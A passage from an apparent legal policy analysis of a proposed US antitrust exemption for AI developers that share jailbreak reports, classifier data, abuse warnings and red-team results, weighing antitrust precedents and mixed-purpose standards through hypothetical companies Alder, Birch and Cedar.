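Under the bill, the exemption depends on why Alder acted. If Alder suspected a cyber weapon on Tuesday and the users turned out to be scammers, the exemption should still apply, because "investigating" a covered risk is itself a protected purpose. If Alder was convinced that it had found scammers and sent the signal to stop them, Birch's discovery on Friday doesn't make the exemption apply. The discovery makes the signal more valuable but doesn't change Alder's reason for sending it.

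Most cases would probably fall between these two, because on Tuesday Alder would have only a weak suspicion of several things. Anthropic says that an operation's sophistication no longer suggests that a government is behind it, because AI gives individuals abilities that once required a skilled team. CyberScoop reports that in one of Anthropic's cases, Chinese undergraduates ran an operation that produced software exploits. Their nationality alone wouldn't show that they worked for a covered nation, although the exploits might qualify as offensive cyber weapons.

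Suppose Alder sends signals about 1,000 accounts in a year, and later investigation finds that 900 belonged to scammers, 80 to innocent customers and 20 to people building cyber weapons. A plaintiff would say Alder was running a fraud-prevention service. Alder would answer that any search for rare offenders mostly finds other people. Both could be right, so the court might ask whether Alder would have sent the same signals if it had known that all 1,000 accounts belonged to scammers. If its fraud team would have sent them anyway, Alder would struggle to prove that stopping fraud was an insubstantial part of its purpose.

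With an automatic feed, nobody considers each signal before it goes out, so the court would also have to infer a purpose from the rule that selects the signals. Alder could limit the feed to accounts that its weapons or hacking classifiers had flagged, and would then have a record of why it sent each signal. But this feed would have omitted the 40 accounts with the stolen card.

Alder cannot always wait until it is certain to act. In one of Anthropic's cases, an intruder who started with a single stolen developer token gained full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Congress could reduce the uncertainty with a legal presumption about purpose, but the July bill contains none.

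Birch has a different problem, because the bill also regulates how a recipient uses the information. Suppose Birch checks the accounts for covered risks and finds only a romance scam. It would be absurd for Birch to leave the scammers alone to keep its exemption. Birch's best argument is that it used Alder's signal to investigate a covered risk, as the bill allows, and then banned the scammers on the evidence in its own logs. A plaintiff could reply that Birch would never have opened those logs without the signal. Birch would be safer if it recorded its decision to investigate separately from its decision to ban.

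### The Frontier Model Forum director's testimony

Just Security quotes Chris Meserole's testimony about Forum members' reluctance to discuss distillation, which he gave to a House Homeland Security subcommittee on 4 June 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) quotes him calling for "robust discussion" of ways to stop foreign-linked copying.

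In his more restrained written statement, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) asked for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under existing antitrust and export control law. He didn't ask for an exemption and said he would not advocate specific policy measures. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, so this doesn't show that he opposed an exemption. Still, his testimony is better evidence that members were uncertain about existing law than that they needed a new statute.

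The Frontier Model Forum's agreement allows members to share details of potential attackers as well as jailbreaks. In April, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation. Its unnamed sources said that the companies still limited what they shared because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed.

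These descriptions are compatible if members exchanged some information about attackers but did not decide together how to respond. A lawyer could sensibly draw the line there. The agreement's definition of threats also leaves out much ordinary misuse. For example, a romance scammer who pays for a genuine account and asks for translations doesn't obviously fit it.

### Warnings, blocklists and agreements to ban

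In antitrust law, a boycott usually means an agreement among businesses not to deal with someone. Therefore, whether the bill's exclusion for "boycotting" applies to a shared blocklist depends largely on what the companies have agreed to do with the list.

Alder might tell Birch, "We banned this account after it asked for malware aimed at a water utility, and we are moderately confident that the request was serious." Birch can then check its own records and keep the customer if it disagrees. This is a warning and would be hard to call a boycott. If clause 3 required Birch and Cedar to ban everyone Alder bans, it would be an agreement not to deal with those people, whatever the companies called it.

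A blocklist that each company's software applies automatically is harder to classify. The companies may never have promised to follow it, but a plaintiff could ask a court to infer an agreement if all three blocked every name without checking. Birch's best evidence against an agreement would be a record of listed accounts it reviewed and decided to keep.

Independent review also protects innocent customers. Suppose each of the three companies bans 10,000 accounts a year and 2% of the bans are mistakes, with no account banned twice. If the companies all enforce one another's bans, 600 innocent customers lose access to all three services. If each company reviews the others' bans and catches 90% of the mistakes, only about six lose access to all three. The real number would be higher, because Birch and Cedar might both believe the same misleading signal, but the difference would still be large.

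A business that the companies ban by mistake might bring an antitrust suit, though real scammers are unlikely to. In Anthropic's ShinyHunters case, attackers stole customers' keys to AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A ban based on that key would have affected a victim of the theft. A routing service such as OpenRouter could lose even more, because it sends many customers' requests to AI companies under its own credentials, and one abusive customer could put the whole service on the list. Mondaq advises companies to assess such exclusionary effects before they begin a safety collaboration.

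The companies would argue that they were excluding criminals, not competitors, and that Congress can't have meant to forbid this when it wrote "boycotting". That argument is fairly strong when the blocklist excludes someone seeking a weapon, but weaker when it wrongly accuses a routing service or a small AI company of copying models. If the court rejected the argument, the blocklist would lose the exemption, though ordinary antitrust law might still allow it.

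The bill may give more protection to an open agreement to ban customers, because the boycott exclusion doesn't apply to the separate provision for agreements that limit the use of AI. Alder, Birch and Cedar could notify the Justice Department that they intend to refuse service to anyone they find seeking help with a biological weapon, and claim the exemption on that basis. A plaintiff would object that the provision covers limits on AI systems, not bans on named customers, and that Congress wouldn't have excluded boycotts from one provision only to allow them in the next. The text slightly favours the companies, but relying on it would be a considerable risk.

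Such an agreement would at least avoid much of the timing problem, because it would apply only after an investigator had found that the customer wanted a weapon. It couldn't cover people the companies had banned for ordinary fraud.

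## What law governs sharing that falls outside the exemption

If a court rejects the Schiff-Banks defence for everything that Alder, Birch and Cedar did under their agreement, the customer suing them must still prove that the agreement harmed competition and that this harm cost the customer money. If the customer succeeds, the companies owe treble damages and may have to end the agreement. If the customer fails, the companies owe no damages, but each may have spent millions of dollars on lawyers.

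Proving a loss can be difficult. In 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed claims by consumers who said that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. A customer who challenged an exchange of jailbreak reports would have to show how repairing a security flaw had left customers worse off.

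### Safety as a reason to compete less

The leading case on safety is the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless design work that would endanger the public.

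The Court refused to consider whether this was true. Congress had already decided in the Sherman Act that competition is good for buyers, and the Court took that to include competition over quality and safety. Defendants can argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is too dangerous. Each engineer remained free to refuse to bid on price. The Court also left room for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids, which make it harder for clients to compare offers.

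In 1986 the Court applied this reasoning to Indiana dentists who had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers. The dentists said that insurers might misread the X-rays and refuse to pay for necessary treatment. The Court held that an agreement to withhold a service customers want can damage competition just as an agreement on price can. The Court relied on the engineers' case again in 2021, when it rejected the argument that college sports should be treated more leniently because of their social value.

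None of these decisions makes an exception for extreme risks. One antitrust expert polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that the engineers' case arguably stops courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Another noted that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. In the 1980s, for example, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that they weren't immune from an antitrust suit.

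A court can still consider safety when it makes a product better or cheaper. If pooling examples of fraud lets Alder, Birch and Cedar each sell a more secure model, a court can treat that as a benefit to competition. But if they agree to refuse the same requests because customers would otherwise choose the least strict model, they are making much the same argument as the engineers did.

The order of proof also helps companies that only share technical information. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must show substantial harm to competition before the companies need to justify what they did. If an exchange doesn't restrain anyone, the court never has to decide whether safety justifies it.

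### When an exchange of information is unlawful

Competitors can violate Section 1 by exchanging information if the exchange makes them compete less. In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), companies that produced about a third of the country's hardwood sent one another detailed reports on sales, prices, production and stocks, and the manager of the scheme urged them not to produce too much. The Supreme Court held the scheme unlawful.

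Four years later, in *Maple Flooring*, the Court allowed an association to circulate average costs and summaries of past sales. The association didn't reveal individual customers, the figures were also available to the public, and the government hadn't proved that members used them to fix prices.

An exchange of information can be unlawful even if no company promises to charge a particular price. In *Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, what they had most recently charged or quoted specific customers. The Supreme Court held this unlawful because a few companies dominated the market and the exchange tended to keep prices stable. In *United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court said that the most important factors in judging such exchanges include the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

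Recent cases about pricing software raise the same questions. In July 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through a shared program. The Legal 500 reports that the plaintiffs alleged that the hotels exchanged current, non-public prices and occupancy figures and largely followed the program's recommendations. The Ninth Circuit had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels in 2025. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) interprets both decisions as depending on whether the software pools competitors' non-public information.

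That test would be too broad for AI safeguards if it ignored what kind of information is shared. Alder, Birch and Cedar would also pool non-public information to train a classifier, but Birch can't use a collection of phishing requests to learn Alder's prices or how much computing capacity Alder has to sell.

Two older cases are more useful for shared warnings about customers. In *Cement Manufacturers* (1925), some builders ordered the cement for a single job from several suppliers, each under a contract that guaranteed the price. If the market price rose, they could take more cement than the job required at the guaranteed price. The suppliers shared information about these contracts to stop the abuse, and also circulated the names of customers with overdue debts. The Supreme Court allowed both practices, noting there was no proof that the suppliers had agreed on how to treat the listed debtors.

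The dress manufacturers in *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941) refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was unlawful and would not have been justified even if copying the designs broke state law. Courts now judge some boycotts more leniently, but the case remains a serious problem for AI companies that want to jointly cut off customers they accuse of copying their models.

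### The four clauses under ordinary law

| What Alder, Birch and Cedar do | Closest precedent | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange jailbreak reports on released models | *Maple Flooring* | Low |
| Pool classifier data but set their own refusal policies | *Maple Flooring* | Low |
| Warn one another about abusive accounts | *Cement Manufacturers* | Low to moderate |
| Exchange red-team results on unreleased models | *American Column* and *Container* | Moderate |
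| Agree to ban the same customers | *Fashion Originators' Guild* | Fairly high |
| Agree to refuse the same requests | The engineers' and dentists' cases | Fairly high |

The phishing result, which caused problems under the bill, makes almost no difference under clause 1, because it doesn't reveal a price or a plan and Birch remains free to decide what to fix. A fourth developer that the three companies excluded from the exchange would have a more plausible complaint. If customers wouldn't buy a model from a developer without access to the shared warnings, exclusion could seriously weaken that fourth developer. The companies could reduce this risk by admitting any developer that can keep the reports secure.

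Clause 2 is similarly safe as long as each company controls its own policy. If the companies agree to refuse every request the classifier labels as fraud, the bank that wants simulated phishing emails can't get them from any of the three. The companies could argue that the rule makes their products more trustworthy, but the bank would ask why each company couldn't adopt its own rule. Market power would matter too, because the bank would suffer less if several other good models were available.

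The warnings in clause 3 resemble those in the cement case, especially if Alder explains its evidence and lets Birch decide. But a fraud signal may be only a suspicion, unlike most of the information the cement suppliers shared. A promise to enforce one another's bans would also remove the independent decision-making that helped the suppliers' defense.

Clause 4 is the most likely to violate the rules on information exchange, because there are few frontier developers and the results may be current, specific and secret. Alder could lower the risk by waiting until a model is on sale or by having an outside laboratory combine the results. But a warning after launch may come too late, and combined results may hide the flaw that Birch needed to know about.

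### What the agencies have said since 2014

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a policy statement on a similar problem, the sharing of cybersecurity information. According to Mondaq's summary, the agencies considered properly designed sharing of technical threat information unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered threat signatures, indicators and defensive measures, and distinguished them from prices, output, costs, customers and strategic plans. This reasoning fits a jailbreak report well, whether the jailbreak helps with weapons or scams, because it depends on what companies share and not on how severe the threat is.

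The statement is less helpful for clauses 3 and 4, which involve exchanges it wasn't written for. An address used in an attack is a familiar type of threat indicator, but an accusation against a paying customer also discloses information about that customer. Red-team results can reveal strategic plans.

For other forms of cooperation, companies relied on the general guidelines the agencies issued in 2000. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024, saying they no longer gave the public reliable guidance, according to Mondaq's *DOJ, FTC Seek Public Comment On Restoring Guidelines Governing Competitor Collaborations*. The agencies cited AI and algorithmic pricing as examples of changes the guidelines didn't address. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, notes that the agencies also objected that the guidelines relied on older policy statements, which included safety zones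 and which the agencies had already withdrawn.

Restoring the old safety zones wouldn't help frontier AI companies much. The 2000 guidelines protected many collaborations whose participants together had no more than 20% of the affected market, and the leading developers would probably exceed that. An earlier zone for exchanges of health-care data required the information to be more than three months old, but a jailbreak report is most useful on the day Alder finds the flaw.

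In February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for public comment on replacement guidelines, including specifically on information and data sharing. Comments were originally due on 24 April. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still revising the guidelines, and several of the experts it polled in November asked for guidance. There is no sign that the agencies had issued general guidelines or a new AI statement by December.

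A narrower update may come first. On 17 September, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said the administration was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance for AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern but said none had asked.

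Officials' views can change quickly. In April, Woodward's predecessor, Omeed Assefi, warned companies about "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In July, President Trump nominated Adam Candeub as the division's permanent head. New guidance could persuade a court in a private suit, as Mondaq points out, but a company can't be sure the next head will keep it.

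### The dispute over whether companies need an exemption

The public argument in September 2026 was mostly about slowing AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its work. The Indian Express reported that he wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". On 15 September, FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson said he was suspicious of such requests, but gave this as a personal opinion.

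The exemptions Ferguson doubted would let companies agree to limit AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His remarks are therefore weak evidence of how he would treat a jailbreak report. In February he had supported new collaboration guidelines and complained that the withdrawal of the old ones left businesses "in the dark".

Woodward suggested that existing law could accommodate technical cooperation on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. That is probably right for most of the cooperation covered by clauses 1 and 2, but it doesn't settle which cooperation is legitimate in difficult cases. Kanter also worried that an exemption might shelter cartel-like conduct.

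OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver and compared joint safety work with cooperation among airlines, according to NDTV Profit. Three days later, subscribers filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. The complaint cites Amodei's essay and the other executives' public expressions of support (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to an agreement.

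The lawsuit gives some support to the claim that cooperation is legally dangerous, since private plaintiffs sued within a week, while the agencies were still considering guidance. But a complaint contains only allegations, and this one doesn't challenge the exchange of jailbreaks or classifiers.

The Law Reform Institute and the sponsors of the Schiff-Banks bill apply the deterrence argument to technical work too, but the summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office cites no judgment against companies for such work. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, Anthropic has also asked for clearer antitrust rules on cooperation over safety standards.

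Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption, although many wanted guidance or faster business review letters. One opponent conceded that leaving the law unchanged could deter useful cooperation but thought special exceptions would clutter the law. The experts' answers are limited evidence about safeguards, because the Chamber asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

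The case for an exemption is much stronger for joint limits on development, which existing statutes protect only partially, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Companies that want to exchange technical reports would need much less protection.

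### How a small legal risk could stop a useful exchange

Even an unlikely lawsuit could deter Alder if it gains little from helping its competitors. Suppose sharing its phishing report carries a 1% chance of a $50 million judgment, after trebling, for an expected cost of $500,000. Alder expects to gain $200,000 from the exchange, mainly through better warnings in return, so its lawyers advise against sharing the report.

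Suppose Congress creates an exemption that has a 50% chance of succeeding in court. The expected judgment falls to $250,000, which is still more than Alder gains from sharing. Sharing becomes worthwhile only if the exemption's chance of success is above 60%. A narrow or unclear exemption could therefore halve the legal risk without changing Alder's decision.

| Legal position | Expected judgment | Less than the $200,000 benefit? |
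|---|---|---|
| No exemption | $500,000 | No |
| Exemption succeeds half the time | $250,000 | No |
| Exemption succeeds 80% of the time | $100,000 | Yes |
| No exemption, but single damages | About $167,000 | Yes |
| No exemption, and a 0.3% chance of losing | $150,000 | Yes |

In this example, limiting damages to the actual loss encourages sharing more than an exemption that works half the time. Injured customers could still claim their full loss. Congress could offer this limit for technical safety work generally, without asking whether each report concerned weapons or fraud.

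Legal fees can change the result. Suppose Alder has a 5% chance of being sued and would pay $5 million to defend the case. Its expected legal fees are $250,000, which is more than the benefit of sharing, even if Alder is certain to win. An affirmative defence would do little to reduce those fees if Alder had to go through months of document requests to prove its purpose. A rule that let courts dismiss weak claims early would help more.

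Alder's $200,000 also leaves out most of the benefit to everyone else. If the report would prevent $5 million of fraud against Birch's and Cedar's customers, Alder's refusal to share it is bad for society even though it makes financial sense for Alder. Alder might still share the report for the sake of its reputation, or in the hope that its rivals will share in return.

The calculation depends on the invented 1%. At 0.3%, Alder would share without any new law. There is no reliable estimate of the real figure. The Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange jailbreaks, which suggests they consider the risk manageable. Their reluctance to discuss countermeasures against distillation suggests they see greater risk in acting together against customers. These choices support a deterrence argument more strongly for parts of clause 3 than for clause 1.

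### Could the exemption make other sharing look suspect?

The exemption's omission of fraud reports would be a bad reason to hold Alder liable. Congress may have left them out because it thought companies could already share them safely, or because the sponsors were thinking about China and weapons. A plaintiff might still argue that Congress would have protected the exchange of fraud reports if it had thought such exchanges were lawful or desirable. Lawyers call this a negative inference, meaning a conclusion drawn from what a statute leaves out.

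Conduct that falls outside an antitrust exemption may still be legal. The Supreme Court stressed this in *Group Life & Health Insurance v. Royal Drug* (1979), when it decided that an insurer's agreements with pharmacies fell outside the insurance industry's exemption. In May 2026, the Justice Department argued that exemptions didn't shield State Farm and other insurers from claims of a boycott, according to *Insurers’ alleged fire insurance boycott doesn’t merit antitrust exemption, US DOJ says* (May, 2026). If the insurers lose on that point, they would face an antitrust case, but the plaintiffs would still have to prove it.

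Company lawyers may be more cautious than judges. Before the bill passes, a lawyer asked about a phishing report might look at the 2014 statement and approve it. After it passes, the lawyer would have a statute that clearly protects weapons reports and doesn't mention phishing, and might tell the engineers to send only what the statute protects. The company would then share less, even though the law on phishing reports hadn't changed. There is no direct evidence of how often this would happen.

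The bill does little to stop courts from inferring that sharing outside the exemption is unlawful. The U.S. Senate text preserves private suits over any antitrust violation "that is not exempt". On a careful reading, this preserves only claims over actual violations and doesn't make unprotected sharing a violation. But the bill never says that sharing outside the exemption remains lawful if it was lawful before, or that courts should infer nothing from its exclusion. The 2015 cybersecurity statute at least says that it doesn't prohibit new information-sharing relationships.

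The sponsors' summary makes the problem worse by saying, under the heading "What Stays Illegal", that companies are liable for coordination on actions outside the covered risks. Taken literally, that would include lawful cooperation against fraud. The summary isn't part of the bill, and a court should give it little weight, but a cautious lawyer may well read it before the bill itself.

Congress could fix this with a savings clause, a provision that preserves existing rights and law. It might read: "Conduct outside this exemption is lawful or unlawful to the same extent as if this Act had not been enacted." A second sentence could stop plaintiffs from using a company's failed claim to the exemption as evidence that it meant to restrain competition. Without that sentence, Alder might hesitate to claim the exemption in a close case.

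A savings clause would address the negative inference with little harm to customers, who would keep every claim they have now. It wouldn't reduce the chance of a suit below its present level, limit damages or pay Alder's legal fees. If the existing risk already deters Alder from sharing phishing reports, the clause wouldn't remove that deterrent.

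## Allocating immunity by purpose

Congress could loosen the purpose test so that a company with several reasons for sharing would still qualify. This could bring Alder's report within the exemption without adding fraud to the list of covered risks. Charity tax law, attorney-client privilege and foreign-intelligence surveillance all have rules for mixed motives, and their history gives some idea of the drawbacks of a strict or a loose test.

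### Four standards, from strict to loose

The table assumes that Alder must prove its purpose on the balance of probabilities, as it would under the Schiff-Banks bill.

| Standard | What Alder must prove | Evidence that would help | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | It acted to reduce a covered risk, and any other purpose was insubstantial | Records from everyone who influenced the decision | One other substantial purpose |
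| Primary | The covered risk mattered most | A memo, written beforehand, that ranks the reasons | Proof that another reason mattered more |
| Significant | The covered risk was one of the important reasons | The nerve agent result and a note that it influenced the decision | Proof that the weapons concern was trivial or invented |
| Any good-faith protected purpose | It honestly meant to reduce a covered risk, at least in part | A credible statement from the person who sent the report | Proof of dishonesty |

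If Congress chose "primary", it would also have to decide whether the weapons risk must matter more than any other single reason or more than all the others combined. The significant and good-faith standards differ when the protected purpose is real but minor. If Alder sent Birch a long study of payment fraud and sincerely hoped that one paragraph would help against hackers, it would meet the good-faith standard but probably not the significant one.

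Looser standards are also cheaper to litigate. To prove an exclusive purpose, Alder has to show that nobody who influenced the decision cared much about fraud, so the plaintiff can ask for all of those people's messages. Alder can prove a significant purpose with the nerve agent result and one or two witnesses, without having to explain away the fraud team's interest.

### Charities and the "insubstantial part"

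The Better Business Bureau of Washington, a non-profit, warned the public about swindlers, taught people to shop carefully and urged merchants to advertise honestly. It claimed a social security tax exemption for organisations that operate "exclusively" for educational or scientific purposes. In *Better Business Bureau of Washington, D. C., Inc. v. United States*, Justice Murphy (1945) wrote for the Supreme Court that a single non-educational purpose, "if substantial in nature", destroys the exemption, regardless of how many educational purposes the organisation has or how important they are.

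The bureau lost because one of its purposes was to make business more profitable. The Court inferred this purpose from the bureau's name, its activities and its charter, which referred to helping merchants conduct their business "successfully and profitably". The Court didn't need to know what any officer privately intended. A court could likewise infer purpose from the text of clause 1 and the contents of Alder's report.

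The Schiff-Banks definition resembles the tax rule for charities in the Internal Revenue Service's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), though the drafters may not have copied it. A charity fails the tax test if "more than an insubstantial part of its activities" doesn't further an exempt purpose, and a company fails the test in the U.S. Senate text if more than an insubstantial part of "the relevant action" is for other purposes.

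The charity rule is easier to apply because it covers everything the organisation does. An official can look at a year's work and estimate how much of it served other purposes. The bill may require a court to do this for a single email, and nobody can say what fraction of one of Alder's emails was meant to stop fraud. Unlike the bill, which concerns the purpose of the action, the charity rule also concerns what activities accomplish.

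Even so, charity law hasn't produced a clear threshold. Quesenberry complains in *How much unrelated business activity is too much?* that practitioners don't know which test governs a charity's unrelated business. Some authorities suggest that the business must be an insubstantial part of the charity's activities, and others that it may be substantial as long as it isn't the primary purpose. In *American Institute for Economic Research v. United States*, the court said that the size of an organisation's profits could count against an exemption but wasn't necessarily decisive.

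The strict rule stops trade associations from claiming a tax break meant for schools and charities. It also excludes groups that do useful work for mixed reasons. Murphy called the bureau's campaign against fraud "highly commendable" but still denied it the exemption. Alder would face the same risk under the Schiff-Banks bill.

### Legal advice mixed with business

Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer if the client made them to get legal advice. Companies often consult lawyers for both legal and business reasons, and courts disagree about how important the legal purpose must be for the privilege to apply.

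Harry Barko sued his former employer, the defence contractor KBR, alleging that it had inflated costs and accepted kickbacks in wartime Iraq. He asked for the records of KBR's internal investigation. The trial court ordered KBR to hand them over because Defense Department regulations required such investigations, so KBR would have investigated even if it hadn't wanted legal advice.

The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision. Judge Kavanaugh (2014), in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc*, wrote that looking for the one primary purpose of a communication with two overlapping purposes "can be an inherently impossible task". The privilege applied if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes". Companies could therefore obey a rule requiring them to investigate without losing the privilege, but people like Barko lost access to records that might have supported their cases.

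The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, was more cautious. A company and a law firm had withheld some tax documents from a grand jury. They asked the court to protect any document that they wouldn't have created in similar form without the prospect of litigation. Judge Lee (2022) rejected this rule in *In re Grand Jury* and applied a primary-purpose test. He warned that the broader rule would encourage companies "to add layers of lawyers to every business decision".

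Lee left open whether the legal purpose has to be *the* primary purpose or only *a* primary one. He thought the difference would matter only in truly close cases, such as where the legal and business purposes were equally significant. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2023, leaving the appeals courts' tests in place, according to Reed Smith's *In re Grand Jury*. JD Supra reports that the justices seemed worried at argument that companies would abuse a significant-purpose test.

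AI companies might behave as Lee feared. Under a loose standard, Alder could invite a chemist to every meeting with its competitors and describe each exchange as partly about weapons. But the difference between a "primary" and a "significant" purpose would probably matter more often for safeguards than it does for legal advice, because a repair that works on every subject routinely serves several purposes.

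### Surveillance before and after 2001

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created special court orders for surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists. A senior official had to certify that "the purpose" was to obtain foreign intelligence. *In re Sealed Case* (2002), a decision of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, recounts that several courts took this to mean the primary purpose. They wanted to stop the government from using intelligence orders to build ordinary criminal cases.

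In 1995 the Justice Department limited contacts between prosecutors and the FBI's intelligence investigators because it worried that a court would find a criminal purpose if prosecutors were closely involved. Officials came to apply these limits so strictly that people called them "the wall". The Attorney General's review team in 2000 and the General Accounting Office in 2001 concluded that concern about the primary-purpose test had inhibited necessary coordination.

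After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government asked Congress to change "the purpose" to "a purpose". Congress thought this went too far and chose "a significant purpose". In 2002 the Court of Review held that the government needed a "measurable" intelligence purpose. Prosecution could be the main aim, as long as the government had a realistic option of dealing with the suspect another way. An application made only to punish past crimes would still fail.

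The change allowed investigators and prosecutors to work together without endangering their court orders. It also weakened a protection for suspects. Senator Patrick Leahy called it "very problematic" because the FBI could use an intelligence wiretap when its main motive was prosecution. Senator Russ Feingold, the only senator to vote against the legislation, thought the change didn't respect the constitutional limits on searches. The Court of Review upheld the new test but acknowledged that the constitutional question had no definitive answer.

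Testimony to Congress suggested that the old restrictions may have contributed to the FBI missing opportunities to anticipate the September 11 attacks. This isn't proven, but the restrictions' effect on the FBI as an organisation is well documented. Alder would create a similar barrier if its lawyers kept the fraud team away from the weapons specialists.

### One purpose or two?

Suppose Alder's head of safety sends the report because the nerve agent result alarms her. She knows that Birch's repair will also stop phishing, and is pleased that it will.

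She arguably has only one purpose, because people foresee many consequences they don't aim at. A doctor who prescribes a drug knows its side effects but doesn't prescribe it to cause them. She would have sent the same report even if the repair did nothing to stop phishing. *Better Business Bureau* gives this argument some support. Murphy accepted that the bureau's work might "incidentally" educate people, but that didn't give it an educational purpose. By the same reasoning, a foreseen benefit shouldn't create an unprotected purpose.

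The case for two purposes is that Alder wants to prevent fraud and doesn't merely accept it as a side effect of preventing catastrophe. Alder employs people to prevent fraud and probably counts that benefit when deciding how much work a safeguard deserves. It also put the phishing result in the report, knowing that Birch would act on it. If Alder could avoid a second purpose by mentioning weapons first, the strict standard would have little effect.

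An example in the charity regulation supports this side. A museum exhibits work by promising local artists and offers all of it for sale, with 90% of the price going to the artist. The exhibitions promote the arts, but the artists' benefit is substantial and "more than incidental", so the museum isn't exempt. This result doesn't depend on whether the trustees wanted to enrich the artists. However, the example comes from a rule against serving private interests, and a phishing repair would mostly benefit members of the public.

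The better answer depends on whether concern about ordinary harm changed what Alder did. Alder had one purpose if it would have sent the same report to the same companies on the same day even without caring about fraud. It still had one purpose if it included the phishing result only because Birch needed to know how broad the weakness was. It had two purposes if it added phishing examples to help Birch's fraud team, or sent the report early because scammers were using the method.

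Some ordinary crimes are part of a larger threat. The Court of Review gave the example of terrorists who rob banks to pay for a bomb, and said evidence of the robberies should count as evidence of terrorism. A phishing campaign to steal passwords for a water utility's control system would be similar. The crimes of a romance scammer and a chemist who happen to use the same jailbreak are much less connected, because neither crime helps the other.

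### Alder's report under the four standards

Alder's first report contained one successful request on each of three subjects. Suppose the testers had tried 100 prompts, 20 about weapons, 50 about fraud and 30 about sexual images, and Alder had put all of them in the report.

Prompt counts are a poor guide to why Alder sent the report. Counting them would make stopping fraud the report's primary purpose and put weapons last, but testers may write more fraud prompts because these are easier to write and safer to run. Courts do sometimes consider quantity. One tax rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2004) makes an organisation's primary purpose depend on all the circumstances, including the "size and extent" of its different activities.

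Expected harm gives a different answer. The figures below are invented, and the value for each sexual image is especially crude.

| Subject | Harm if Alder doesn't share the report | Expected harm | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack costing $100 billion | $10 million | 62.5% |
| Fraud | 4,000 scams costing $1,000 each | $4 million | 25% |
| Sexual images | 1,000 images, each causing harm valued at $2,000 | $2 million | 12.5% |

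Weapons are now the primary purpose. But if the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm from weapons falls to $1 million, which is 14% of the total, while fraud accounts for 57%. At 1 in 20,000, weapons are the largest source of expected harm but account for less than half of it, so the result depends on whether Congress used "primary" to mean the largest share or more than half. No expert could estimate the chance of an attack precisely enough to choose between these probabilities.

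The third measure is whether Alder would have shared the report because of the weapons risk alone. If sharing it costs Alder $100,000 in staff time and legal risk, and Alder values the weapons benefit at $150,000, it would have shared the report for that benefit alone. But if Alder also values the ordinary benefits at $300,000, it would have shared the report for those alone as well.

The outcome then depends on which question the court asks. Alder wins if the court asks whether the weapons risk was reason enough to share the report, but loses if it asks whether Alder would have kept the report to itself "but for" that risk, because fraud would have been reason enough to share it. The trial court asked a similar but-for question about KBR's investigation. If Alder valued each benefit at only $60,000, it would need both reasons to justify the cost, so it would lose under the first test and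 win under the second.

The next table applies the four standards, assuming that Alder was honest and would have shared the report for the weapons risk alone.

| Measure | Exclusive | Primary | Significant | Any good-faith purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | Fails, because 80% concern ordinary harm | Fails, because fraud is largest | Probably passes | Passes |
| Expected harm | Fails, because at least 37.5% is ordinary | Depends on the chance of an attack | Probably passes | Passes |
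| Shared for weapons alone? | Uncertain, because a second purpose may still be substantial | Uncertain if fraud was also reason enough | Passes | Passes |

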